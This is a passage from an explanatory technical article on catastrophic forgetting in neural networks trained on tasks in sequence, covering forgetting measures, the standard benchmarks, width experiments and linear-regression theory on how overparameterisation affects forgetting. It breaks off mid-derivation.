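# How overparameterisation changes catastrophic forgetting in neural networks that learn tasks in sequence

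## What is catastrophic forgetting, and when is a network overparameterised?

Catastrophic forgetting is the drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures the network's error on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, takes each step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This works well as long as the training set keeps examples of everything the network has to learn, but it works badly when the examples arrive one task at a time, a setting called continual learning.

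In several experiments and theorems, most from 2020 to 2024, larger networks forget less, especially when the extra size comes from wider layers. Other work found a smaller benefit or none. The results disagree partly because "forgetting" and "overparameterised" each have more than one reasonable definition, and different definitions can rank the same two networks differently.

### Training in sequence

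The smallest experiment has two tasks. A network with starting weights $w_0$ trains on task 1 until it does well, reaching weights $w_1$. It then trains from $w_1$ on task 2's examples only, reaching $w_2$. The experimenter tests $w_2$ on fresh examples of both tasks and compares its task 1 score with $w_1$'s. With more tasks, training on each new task starts from the weights reached on the previous one.

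*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, and then the 17 that include a 2. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by the fifteenth trial. People who learn a second list of word pairs that conflicts with the first also forget some of the first list, but they do so gradually, and this contrast led to the network's forgetting being called "catastrophic".

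Researchers expected new learning to disturb the old, but the size of the effect surprised them. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recall in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. A network that scores zero on an earlier task may still retain traces of it. French describes networks that seemed to have lost a task completely but relearned it very quickly, as well as later work that found a deeper loss. Recent studies mostly measure forgetting by accuracy rather than by relearning.

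### Four measures, with a worked example

For a sequence of $T$ tasks, let $a_{t,i}$ be the network's accuracy on task $i$'s test examples after it finishes training on task $t$. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed recording the whole table of these accuracies. Four summaries of the table are relevant here.

Average accuracy is the mean score over all tasks at the very end:

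$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

Learning accuracy is the mean score on each task just after training on it, and so measures how well the network picks up new material:

$$LA = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$$

Average forgetting, which goes back to Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, takes each earlier task's best score during the sequence and subtracts its final score:

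$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i\le t\le T-1} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\right)$$

The forgetting rate, which Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, divides each of those drops by the best score before averaging:

$$FR = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{\max_{i\le t\le T-1} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}}{\max_{i\le t\le T-1} a_{t,i}}$$

Here are two invented models on three tasks of ten classes each.

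| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, after task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| Model A, after task 2 | 70 | 80 | – |
| Model A, after task 3 | 54 | 56 | 85 |
| Model B, after task 1 | 60 | – | – |
| Model B, after task 2 | 40 | 50 | – |
| Model B, after task 3 | 24 | 26 | 55 |

Model A has an average accuracy of (54 + 56 + 85)/3 = 65% and a learning accuracy of (90 + 80 + 85)/3 = 85%. It lost 36 points on task 1 and 24 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 30 points. As shares of its accuracy just after learning each task, those losses are 36/90 = 40% and 24/80 = 30%, which average to a forgetting rate of 35%.

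Model B also lost 36 points and 24 points, so its average forgetting is again 30, but it started from lower scores. Its losses are 36/60 = 60% and 24/50 = 48% of its best scores, which gives a forgetting rate of 54%. Its average accuracy is 35% and its learning accuracy is 55%. The two models tie on average forgetting, but Model A is clearly better on forgetting rate. Graldi and colleagues give an example where the two measures rank models in opposite orders. A fall from 100% to 80% counts as twice the forgetting of a fall from 40% to 30%, but the first model has lost 20% of its original accuracy and the second has lost 25%. The choice of measure matters for any study of network size, because a bigger network often learns each task better to begin with and so has more accuracy to lose.

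When each task's best score is the one straight after its own training, as in the table, the first three measures obey a simple identity:

$$A = LA - \frac{T-1}{T}F$$

For Model A that is 85 − (2/3) × 30 = 65. A wider network can therefore raise its average accuracy by learning better, forgetting less, or both, and average accuracy alone doesn't show which. For example, a network that keeps task 1 perfectly but never learns task 2 has the same average as one that learns task 2 perfectly but forgets task 1 completely.

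Two details of these definitions can mislead. The backward transfer measure of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compares a task's final accuracy with its accuracy straight after training on that task, whereas average forgetting uses the best accuracy so far. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, which is a drop of 0.2 by the first measure and 0.3 by the second. Neither average forgetting nor the forgetting rate corrects for guessing. A network that has lost everything about a two-class task still scores about 50% by guessing, so a fall from 90% counts as 40 points of forgetting, or a rate of 44%. In a ten-class task, the same total loss counts as 80 points, or 89%. It is therefore reasonable to compare raw forgetting across network widths on one benchmark, but mostly not between benchmarks.

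Theorists usually measure forgetting by loss instead of accuracy. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) defines forgetting as the rise in task 1's training loss, $\mathcal{L}_1(w_2) - \mathcal{L}_1(w_1)$. Because this loss is computed on the examples the network trained on, a theorem about it does not automatically apply to test accuracy.

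### What counts as overparameterised

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. In a linear model with $p$ features, fitting $n$ training examples exactly means finding a weight vector $w$ that satisfies $Xw = y$, where the rows of $X$ are the examples and $y$ contains their target values. This gives $n$ equations in $p$ unknowns. If no example is redundant and $p > n$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) uses this comparison between the number of parameters and the number of training examples.

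Real data are often redundant, so overparameterisation depends on the rank $d$ of $X$, the number of independent directions that the examples span. Suppose 1,000 examples with 500 features lie in a space of only 100 dimensions. The model has fewer parameters than examples, but if an exact fit exists, the weights can still move in 400 independent directions without changing any training prediction. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore measure overparameterisation by $\beta = 1 - d/p$, which is 0.8 in this example. When $d = p$, $\beta$ is zero and exactly one set of weights fits the data. This is the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

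Fitting all the tasks in a sequence with one model can require more parameters than fitting each task separately. Goldfarb and colleagues study a second task that is a randomly rotated copy of the first. In that setting, a single $w$ fits both tasks with high probability once $p$ is at least $2d$. A model with $p$ between $d$ and $2d$ is overparameterised for each task separately but may have no solution that fits both.

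Parameters are harder to count in neural networks, because the total depends on depth, width and which layers are wide. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each hidden layer (or of channels, in the convolutional networks common for images). *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the claim about width, lists several networks with three hidden layers for 784-pixel images of digits. With 64 units in every hidden layer, the network has 59,200 parameters. Widening only the second layer to 1,024 units raises the total to 183,100. Widening the first layer instead raises it to 874,200, because that layer connects to every pixel.

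Whether these networks are overparameterised depends on how we count the constraints. The dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training images. The smallest network has slightly fewer parameters than that, and the other two have more. But a network that must match ten target numbers per image has to satisfy 600,000 equations, and only the largest has enough parameters for that. Neither count shows whether gradient descent actually reaches an exact fit.

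Adding parameters does not always make a network more flexible. A network with $q$ inputs, one hidden layer of $k$ units, one output and no nonlinearity has $k(q+1)$ weights, but it can compute only linear functions with $q$ coefficients. Widening it adds parameters but no new functions. Mirzadeh and colleagues use such a network to show that forgetting does not depend on capacity alone. They construct two tasks on which a linear model forgets nothing, while the two-layer network, which can represent the same functions, may forget. The linear definitions apply directly to a network only under lazy training, when its internal features barely change. Outside that regime, width, depth, parameter count and distance from the interpolation threshold are four different quantities, and an experiment that varies one of them usually changes the others too.

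### The recurring benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few artificial task sequences, which experimenters make by altering or dividing a standard image collection.

*Permuted MNIST* shuffles the pixels of the MNIST handwritten digits in a different fixed order for each task. Every task is as hard as the original for a network that treats pixels as an unordered list, but the inputs of different tasks have almost nothing in common. *Rotated MNIST* rotates all the digits by a fixed angle for each task, so neighbouring tasks resemble each other. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks with angles between 0 and 180 degrees. Mirzadeh and colleagues used five, from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 22.5. They chose this over the more usual step of 10 degrees to make differences between models easier to see. *Split CIFAR* divides the classes in a collection of small colour photographs among the tasks.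 Split CIFAR-10 normally has five tasks of two classes. Split CIFAR-100 has 20 tasks of five classes in some papers and ten tasks of ten in others.

Permuted MNIST is often considered too artificial, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reported that the field had largely stopped using it. However, *ONG* (2025), a paper on a modified form of gradient descent, still tests on the permuted and rotated digits. The artificiality is partly an advantage for studying network size, because the experimenter controls how much the tasks have in common.

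Forgetting depends on the arrangement of the output layer as much as on the images. With separate heads, each task has its own output units, and at test time the network is given the task's identity and uses the matching head. With a shared head, all tasks use the same output units. Studies of width typically use separate heads for Split CIFAR and a shared head for Rotated and Permuted MNIST. When heads are separate, training on task 2 doesn't change task 1's head, so any forgetting of task 1 must come from changes in the layers below. When the head is shared, training on task 2 can also overwrite the output weights that task 1 uses.

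Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) point out in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that a network with a shared output layer can also be given two different problems. If MNIST is split into five pairs of digits, the network may have to say only whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, without knowing which pair, or it may have to name the digit out of all ten. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, the same basic network, trained in sequence with no protection against forgetting, ended at 84.3% accuracy when it was told the task, 60.1% when it had to say first or second without being told, and 19.9% when it had to name the digit, which is about what it would score if it recognised only the final pair. Forgetting figures from separate-head and shared-head experiments are therefore not interchangeable.

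### Why spare capacity is not enough

A large network might forget less because it has room for both old and new knowledge. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue more precisely that overparameterisation makes it likely that some solution to task B lies close to the solution already found for task A.

Even modest networks seem to have room for all the tasks. On the split digits with the task known, where sequential training gave 84.3%, van de Ven and colleagues got 99.7% from the same network by training on all tasks together. They also divided the same parameter budget into five small networks, one per pair of digits, and got 99.6%. On Split CIFAR-100, sequential training gave 61.4%, joint training 78.8% and separate networks 76.8%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found a wider gap on 20 rotations of MNIST, using a network with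 two hidden layers of only 100 units. It reached 89% when the tasks' examples were shuffled together and 43% when the tasks came in sequence, with five passes over the data in both cases. A shortage of capacity cannot explain these gaps, because networks of the same size did much better when trained on all the tasks together.

What plain gradient descent lacks is any reason to use the room. Its update on task 2 is

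$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_2(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and task 1's loss appears nowhere in it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a penalty for moving weights that mattered to task A precisely because ordinary training does not go looking for the nearby solution that suits both.

A linear model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose task 1 requires the output 1 on the input (1, 0), and task 2 requires the output 0 on the input (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. Starting from zero, gradient descent on task 1 reaches (1, 0). Training on task 2 can then move the weights only along that task's input, (1, 1), so they stop at (0.5, −0.5), which solves task 2 but lowers task 1's output from 1 to 0.5. Adding a third weight whose input is zero in both tasks makes the model more overparameterised ($\beta$ for each task rises from 1/2 to 2/3) but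 doesn't change how much it forgets. If task 2's input were (0, 1) instead, the model would forget nothing, with or without the third weight. Extra parameters reduce forgetting of task 1 here only if they reduce the overlap between the directions in which the two tasks move the weights.

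## How much less do wider networks forget when trained from scratch?

In the best-known width experiments, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the widest networks forgot about a quarter less than the narrowest. They trained every network on the same task sequences, starting from random weights and using no protection against forgetting. Average forgetting fell by 28% on rotated digits when the hidden layers became 64 times wider, and by 21% on small photographs when they became 8 times wider. An earlier study found almost no effect of width, but it differed in so many ways that the two are hard to compare directly.

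### Rotated digits and split photographs

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 2,048 units on the five tasks of Rotated MNIST. For the 20 five-class tasks of Split CIFAR-100, they used WideResNet-10, a ten-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, and multiplied its channels by a width factor of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Every network made five passes (epochs) through each task's training data. To avoid favouring one width, they tried a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings and reported each model's best result. The figures below are means over five random initialisations, with standard deviations.

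| Benchmark | Width | Average forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 32 | 36.9 ± 1.3 | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 65.9 ± 1.0 |
| | 128 | 31.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| | 512 | 29.6 ± 0.4 | 96.4 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.3 |
| | 2,048 | 26.7 ± 0.5 | 96.6 ± 0.6 | 75.2 ± 0.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | ×1 | 37.3 ± 2.6 | 81.1 ± 4.4 | 47.1 ± 2.6 |
| | ×2 | 34.9 ± 1.7 | 82.9 ± 5.2 | 49.7 ± 1.5 |
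| | ×4 | 33.8 ± 2.2 | 83.9 ± 6.5 | 53.8 ± 2.7 |
| | ×8 | 29.4 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.2 | 59.7 ± 2.3 |

Forgetting falls with each increase in width on both benchmarks. The result is firmer for the digits, where the total fall of 10.2 points is many times the variation between runs. On the photographs, the 1.1-point difference between width factors 2 and 4 could easily be noise, but the 7.9-point difference between factors 1 and 8 probably isn't.

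Learning accuracy rose with width on both benchmarks, so the wider networks did not score better on forgetting by learning less in the first place. The rise was only 1.1 points on the digits. It was 6.4 points on the photographs, but the runs varied by nearly as much, partly because each run assigned different classes to the tasks. It seems safest to conclude that the wider networks learned each task at least as well as the narrow ones.

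The identity $A = LA - \frac{T-1}{T}F$ splits the rise in average accuracy between better learning and reduced forgetting. On the digits, average accuracy rose by 9.3 points, of which reduced forgetting accounts for 0.8 × 10.2 ≈ 8.2 and better learning for the other 1.1. On the photographs, it rose by 12.6 points, with reduced forgetting contributing 0.95 × 7.9 ≈ 7.5 and better learning 6.4. (These add up to slightly more than 12.6 because some tasks reached their best accuracy later in the sequence.) Attributing the whole rise to reduced forgetting would therefore overstate its effect slightly on the digits and greatly on the photographs.

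Dividing average forgetting by learning accuracy gives a rough forgetting rate. It falls from 39% to 28% on the digits and from 46% to 34% on the photographs. Measured this way, the relative improvement on the photographs is about 27% instead of 21%.

Widening the network from 32 to 2,048 units multiplies the number of parameters by about 220, from 26,500 to 5.8 million, yet the widest network still loses 27 points per earlier task. Mirzadeh and colleagues warn against using width as a remedy because of the computing time and energy it requires. The smallest network has fewer parameters than MNIST has training images, and the largest has almost 100 times as many parameters as images. Forgetting falls throughout this range with no obvious jump, but four widths are too few to locate a threshold. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* reports shrinking gains in experiments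 with still wider networks.

### Other kinds of network

*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more architectures, with ten epochs per task on Split CIFAR-100. Forgetting fell by the largest proportion in plain convolutional networks with three convolutional layers. Giving them 16 times as many channels cut average forgetting by 63%, from 12.6 to 4.7 points, while learning accuracy rose from 74.1% to 81.0%. WideResNets with 10, 16 and 28 layers forgot between 3.7 and 4.8 points less when their width factor rose from 2 to 10. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph collection divided into ten tasks of 100 classes, making a plain convolutional network four times as wide cut forgetting from 5.4 to 2.8 points.

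Some other comparisons are harder to interpret. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, forgot 12.2 points instead of 21.9 when their hidden size doubled, but their learning accuracy also fell from 71.4% to 67.4%, so weaker learning may explain some of the improvement. On Split CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 forgot 9.5 points and ResNet-34 forgot 39.9, which the paper attributes to ResNet-50's layers being four times as wide. But on ImageNet-1K the same two networks differ by 1.7 points, and two tables in the paper give conflicting results for which one forgot less.

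The width of the layer that feeds the final classifier may matter a good deal. ResNets normally end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of values with its average and so leaves the classifier with few inputs. When Mirzadeh and colleagues removed this step from ResNet-18, forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 36.8 to 11.2 points, although the number of parameters rose by only 6% and learning accuracy barely changed. To test whether pooling itself was the cause, they added it to a plain convolutional network, which reduced the classifier's inputs from 8,192 to 512 and raised forgetting from 8.7 to 14.3 points. Widening the last convolutional layer to restore the 8,192 inputs, with the pooling still in place, lowered forgetting to 5.2 points.

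### Width compared with stored examples

A common remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the learner keeps a few old examples and reuses them during later tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two versions at every width. Experience replay (ER) mixes stored examples into the new training data. A-GEM corrects an update if it would increase the loss on the stored examples. The buffer held 125 images for the digits and 100 for the photographs, an average of one image per class in Split CIFAR-100.

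| Benchmark | Method | Forgetting, narrowest network | Forgetting, widest network | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | No protection | 36.9 | 26.7 | 28% |
| | ER | 34.6 | 24.6 | 29% |
| | A-GEM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 26% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | No protection | 37.3 | 29.4 | 21% |
| | ER | 24.7 | 18.8 | 24% |
| | A-GEM | 21.5 | 17.7 | 18% |

On the digits, a network with 128 units per layer and no stored examples forgot 31.5 points, less than the 32-unit network forgot with either replay method and a small buffer.

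On the photographs, the widest unprotected network finished with 59.7% average accuracy, ahead of the narrowest network with ER (51.6%) or A-GEM (54.2%). But the narrow networks with replay forgot 5 to 8 points less. They ended with lower accuracy because they learned the new tasks less well. Their average accuracy and forgetting imply a learning accuracy of at most about 75%, compared with 87.5% for the wide network. The claim that widening a network is comparable to adding a small replay buffer therefore holds for final accuracy on this benchmark, but not for forgetting.

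Widening a network still reduces forgetting when the network also uses replay. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the two benefits additive. This fits the digits reasonably well, since widening lowers forgetting by 10.2 points without replay, 10.0 with ER and 8.7 with A-GEM. On the photographs, the reduction shrinks from 7.9 points without replay to 5.9 with ER and 3.8 with A-GEM, so it seems more accurate to say that width removes roughly a fifth of whatever forgetting remains.

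They also tried three methods on Rotated MNIST that do not rely on replaying a buffer in this way. One was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the weight penalty of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Another, Learning without Forgetting, trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs while it learns the new task. The third, Mode Connectivity SGD, looks for weights that a path of low loss connects to earlier solutions. Wider networks forgot less under all three methods, but width helped least with EWC.

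### Permuted digits

*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* describes a similar experiment on ten tasks from Permuted MNIST, which are less alike than the rotated digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 400, 1,200, 2,000, 2,800 or 3,600 units, so even the narrowest had about 478,000 parameters. Plain gradient descent ran for five epochs per task. The experiment also tested EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI) for comparison. SI is a related method that estimates each weight's importance during training and penalises later changes to important weights.

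Average accuracy under plain training dropped considerably as the tasks accumulated, and widening the network recovered what the paper calls a "significant fraction" of the gain from SI or EWC. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the size of the effect is less precise than in the rotated-digit experiment. The curves also show average accuracy over the tasks seen so far, which combines learning and forgetting. The 2022 preprint said that overparameterisation could account for a majority of the networks' performance drop, but the 2023 conference version makes that claim only about its linear model.

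The comparison with SI and EWC is also somewhat doubtful. The preprint's table of settings lists dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, at a rate of 0.5 for plain gradient descent and zero for the two protective methods. The published table has no dropout row. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found in earlier work that dropout can itself reduce forgetting, so it may have given plain training an advantage. Dropout less obviously explains the differences among the plain networks, which shared the same listed settings. EWC had further disadvantages, because its default settings performed poorly until the experimenters tuned them, and it needed too much computation for them to test it above 2,000 units.

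*Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) describes this experiment as a replication of the rotated-digit result. The experiment supports an effect in the same direction on less similar tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reduced forgetting.

### An earlier null result

Two years before the main width experiments, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the same effect and found very little. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five, each with its own head, and varied the width of three convolutional architectures: VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds shortcuts; and DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers in their block. Each network trained for 30 epochs per task, long enough to classify every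 training image correctly.

Wider networks did better on each task, as expected. But Ramasesh and colleagues were surprised to find that the percentage drop in task 1 accuracy after training on task 2 hardly changed with width, even across a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts. This held for all three architectures. Graldi and colleagues later also found that width did not reduce forgetting on Split CIFAR-10, or on five two-class tasks from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection.

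The closest comparison is with the Split CIFAR-100 experiment, which also used small photographs, convolutional networks and separate heads.

| Design choice | Mirzadeh and colleagues, Split CIFAR-100 | Ramasesh and colleagues, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 2 tasks of 5 classes |
| Training images per task | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Epochs per task | 5 | 30 |
| Weight updates per task | About 400 | About 5,900 |
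| Range of widths | 8-fold | About 3-fold |
| Training settings | Best of a grid for each model | One learning rate per architecture |
| Measure | Average forgetting over earlier tasks | Percentage drop on task 1 |

The most obvious difference is the length of training. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* stopped training after five epochs, whether or not a network had fitted its data exactly. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) notes later work claiming that the benefit of width disappears when training continues to convergence. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because the Rotated MNIST networks received about 4,700 updates per task and still benefited from width.

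The range of widths also matters. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of the number of channels, so a tenfold range of parameters is only about a threefold range of width. In the Split CIFAR-100 experiment, even a fourfold widening, from factor 1 to 4, reduced forgetting by just 3.5 points, which would be easy to miss with standard deviations of around two points.

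The choice of measure looks less important. Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported forgetting for the first task alone, and on Split CIFAR-100 it fell from 42 points in the narrowest network to 31 in the widest. But they measured this after 20 tasks, whereas the 2020 experiment ended after the second. Over those 20 tasks, the widest network's lead in accuracy over the narrowest grew from about 4 points to more than 12.

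## Why can spare dimensions protect an earlier task in linear regression?

When gradient descent trains a linear model on a new task, it changes the weights only along the directions that the new task's inputs span. In a space with many dimensions, those directions tend to overlap little with the ones the earlier task uses, so the new training disturbs less of what the model learned before. This effect can be calculated exactly in linear regression. However, the calculations also show that in one widely used model of the data, increasing the number of dimensions $p$ reduces forgetting mostly by reducing how much the model learns in the first place.

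### Learning a task as a projection

Let the rows of $X$ be a task's inputs, $y$ its targets, and $w$ the model's weights. The gradient of the squared loss $\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $2X^\top(Xw-y)$, a weighted sum of the inputs. Every step of gradient descent therefore lies in the span of the inputs, and so does the total change in $w$.

If the task has exact solutions, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one of them. Any other exact solution differs from it by a vector $v$ with $Xv=0$, which is perpendicular to every input and therefore to the movement so far. By Pythagoras, that other solution lies further from the starting point. Gradient descent thus stops at the exact solution nearest to where it began:

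$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t^{+}(y_t - X_t w_{t-1})$$

Here $X_t^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, turns the current prediction errors into the smallest weight change that removes them.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, applied this rule to tasks that share at least one exact solution $w^*$. Substituting $y_t = X_t w^*$ gives

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*), \qquad P_t = I - X_t^{+}X_t,$$

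where $P_t$ is the projection that deletes whatever lies along task $t$'s inputs. After task 1, the remaining gap between the weights and $w^*$ is perpendicular to task 1's inputs, so the model makes no errors on them. Training on task 2 deletes the part of that gap that lies along task 2's inputs. If those inputs are partly aligned with task 1's, what is left of the gap is no longer perpendicular to task 1's inputs, and errors on task 1 reappear. This can happen even though a projection never increases the distance to $w^*$.

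Evron and colleagues prove that learning two tasks in sequence is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, only if every principal angle between their input spans is 0° or 90°. Principal angles measure how one subspace tilts relative to another. They also show that spare dimensions alone don't guarantee protection, by constructing long sequences in which every task has infinitely many exact solutions and one weight vector, $w^*$, solves them all, yet the model forgets almost everything. Each task closely resembles the one before it, which keeps the weights far from $w^*$, and the last task's solution space is nearly perpendicular to those of most earlier tasks.

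Forgetting does fade if the same tasks keep returning in random order. The 2022 bound for that case is $9(p-\bar r)/k$ after $k$ rounds of training, where $\bar r$ is the average rank of the tasks, so it weakens as the number of dimensions $p$ grows. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) replaces it with a bound that does not contain $p$, namely $10R^2\|w^*\|^2/k$, where $R$ bounds the size of the tasks' data matrices.

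### One input per task

The smallest example has one input of length 1 per task, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with inner product $c$. Both labels are 1 and the weights start at zero. Training on task 1 gives $w_1 = x_1$. The model's output on $x_2$ is then $c$, so training on task 2 has to add the missing $1-c$:

$$w_2 = x_1 + (1-c)\,x_2$$

The output on $x_1$ is now $1 + c(1-c)$ instead of 1, so the squared error is $c^2(1-c)^2$. The factor $1-c$ is how much the output on task 2 still had to change, and the factor $c$ is how much of that change carries over to task 1. If the labels are 1 and −1, the output on task 2 has to change by $-(1+c)$, and the squared error on task 1 becomes $c^2(1+c)^2$.

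| Inner product $c$ | Task 1 error, labels 1 and 1 | Task 1 error, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0121 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 2.9241 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

When the two tasks have matching labels, forgetting is worst at $c=1/2$ and vanishes at $c=1$, where the inputs coincide. With opposite labels, it keeps growing as $c$ increases to 1, where the same input has two opposite labels.

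Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in random directions in $p$ dimensions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and each has the same average, so the average of $c^2$ is $1/p$. The average error on task 1 is $1/p + 3/(p(p+2))$, which is 0.125 for $p=10$ and 0.001 for $p=1{,}000$. This average is the same for matching and opposite labels, because $c$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

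Extra dimensions help only if they separate the inputs, as in the earlier example with a third weight. Copying every feature, for instance, doubles $p$ but leaves $c$ unchanged once we rescale the inputs to length 1.

### A theorem about rotated tasks

Goldfarb and Hand extended this argument to $n$ examples per task in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*. In their model, each example begins as $d$ hidden variables $z$, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and its label is $y = z^\top\theta$ for some fixed $\theta$. The learner sees only $p$ noisy mixtures of the hidden variables:

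$$x = Wz + u, \qquad W^\top W = p\gamma I_d$$

The vector $u$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\gamma$ sets the signal strength relative to that noise. Task 2 keeps task 1's labels but applies one random rotation to all the inputs, as an idealised version of Permuted MNIST. The interesting case is $d<n<p$, with more examples than hidden variables and more features than examples.

The rotation turns task 2's $n$ inputs into a random $n$-dimensional subspace. Such a subspace contains, on average, a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, just as a single random direction contains $1/p$. Training on task 2 therefore disturbs a part of task 1's solution whose relative length is about $\sqrt{n/p}$. Write $R_1$ for the expected squared error on fresh examples of task 1. The 2023 theorem requires $n \ge d$ and $p \ge \max(17n, 1/\gamma)$, and then with high probability

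$$R_1(w_2) - R_1(w_1) \le \left(66\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}} + \frac{12}{p\gamma}\right)\|\theta\|^2.$$

A bound on the increase alone leaves open whether the model had learned task 1 at all. Goldfarb and Hand closed that gap in 2025. For $n \ge d$, $p \ge 20n$ and $\gamma \ge 1/\sqrt{nd}$, they proved that with high probability

$$\frac{R_1(w_1)}{\|\theta\|^2} \le 72\sqrt{d/n} + 18\,n/p, \qquad \frac{R_1(w_2)}{\|\theta\|^2} \le 72\sqrt{d/n} + 96\sqrt{n/p}.$$

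They also bounded the ratio of forgetting to initial learning. With enough examples per hidden variable, this bound tends to zero as $p$ grows.

The constants are very large. A model that always outputs zero has a risk of $\|\theta\|^2$, so a bound above that is uninformative. At $p=17n$ the 2023 bound is at least 16 times this risk, and it falls below $\|\theta\|^2$ only when $p$ exceeds about 4,400$n$. For the bound on $R_1(w_2)$ to be informative, $p$ must exceed about 9,200$n$ and $n$ must exceed about 5,200$d$. The theorem is useful for its scaling, since quadrupling $p$ halves the main term, but not for choosing a model's size in practice.

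The effect appears much sooner. In a simulation with 20 hidden variables and 100 examples, averaged over 100 random draws, the risk on task 1 was measured before and after training on task 2. Both risks fell as $p$ rose from just above 100 to 2,000, and both stayed below the risk of the zero model. The gap between them also appeared to narrow.

The theorem doesn't apply near the interpolation threshold, where $p$ is close to $n$. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, explain that for a single task with noisy labels, the only weight vector that fits the data at this threshold also fits the noise, and small changes in the noise change it a great deal. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent can converge to the one nearest its starting point,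 which reduces the effect of noise. Goldfarb and Hand's model has noise in its features instead of its labels, but it can be rewritten as an equivalent model with noise in the labels.

### Exact formulas for forgetting and final error

In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) derived exact averages instead of bounds. In their model, all $p$ features are independent standard Gaussian variables in every task. Task $i$ has $n$ examples, its own true weights $w_i^*$, and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The error of weights $w$ on task $i$ is $\|w-w_i^*\|^2$, the expected squared error on new noise-free examples. The overparameterisation ratio is $r = 1-n/p$.

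The result follows from the projection rule. Training on task $t+1$ replaces the weights' component along $n$ random directions with the corresponding component of $w_{t+1}^*$, plus noise, and leaves the rest alone. The replaced and retained parts are perpendicular, so their average squared lengths add:

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}-w_i^*\|^2 = r\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t-w_i^*\|^2 + \frac{n}{p}\|w_{t+1}^*-w_i^*\|^2 + \frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1}$$

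Applying this twice, starting from zero weights, and subtracting task 1's error after task 1 from its error after task 2 gives the forgetting for two tasks:

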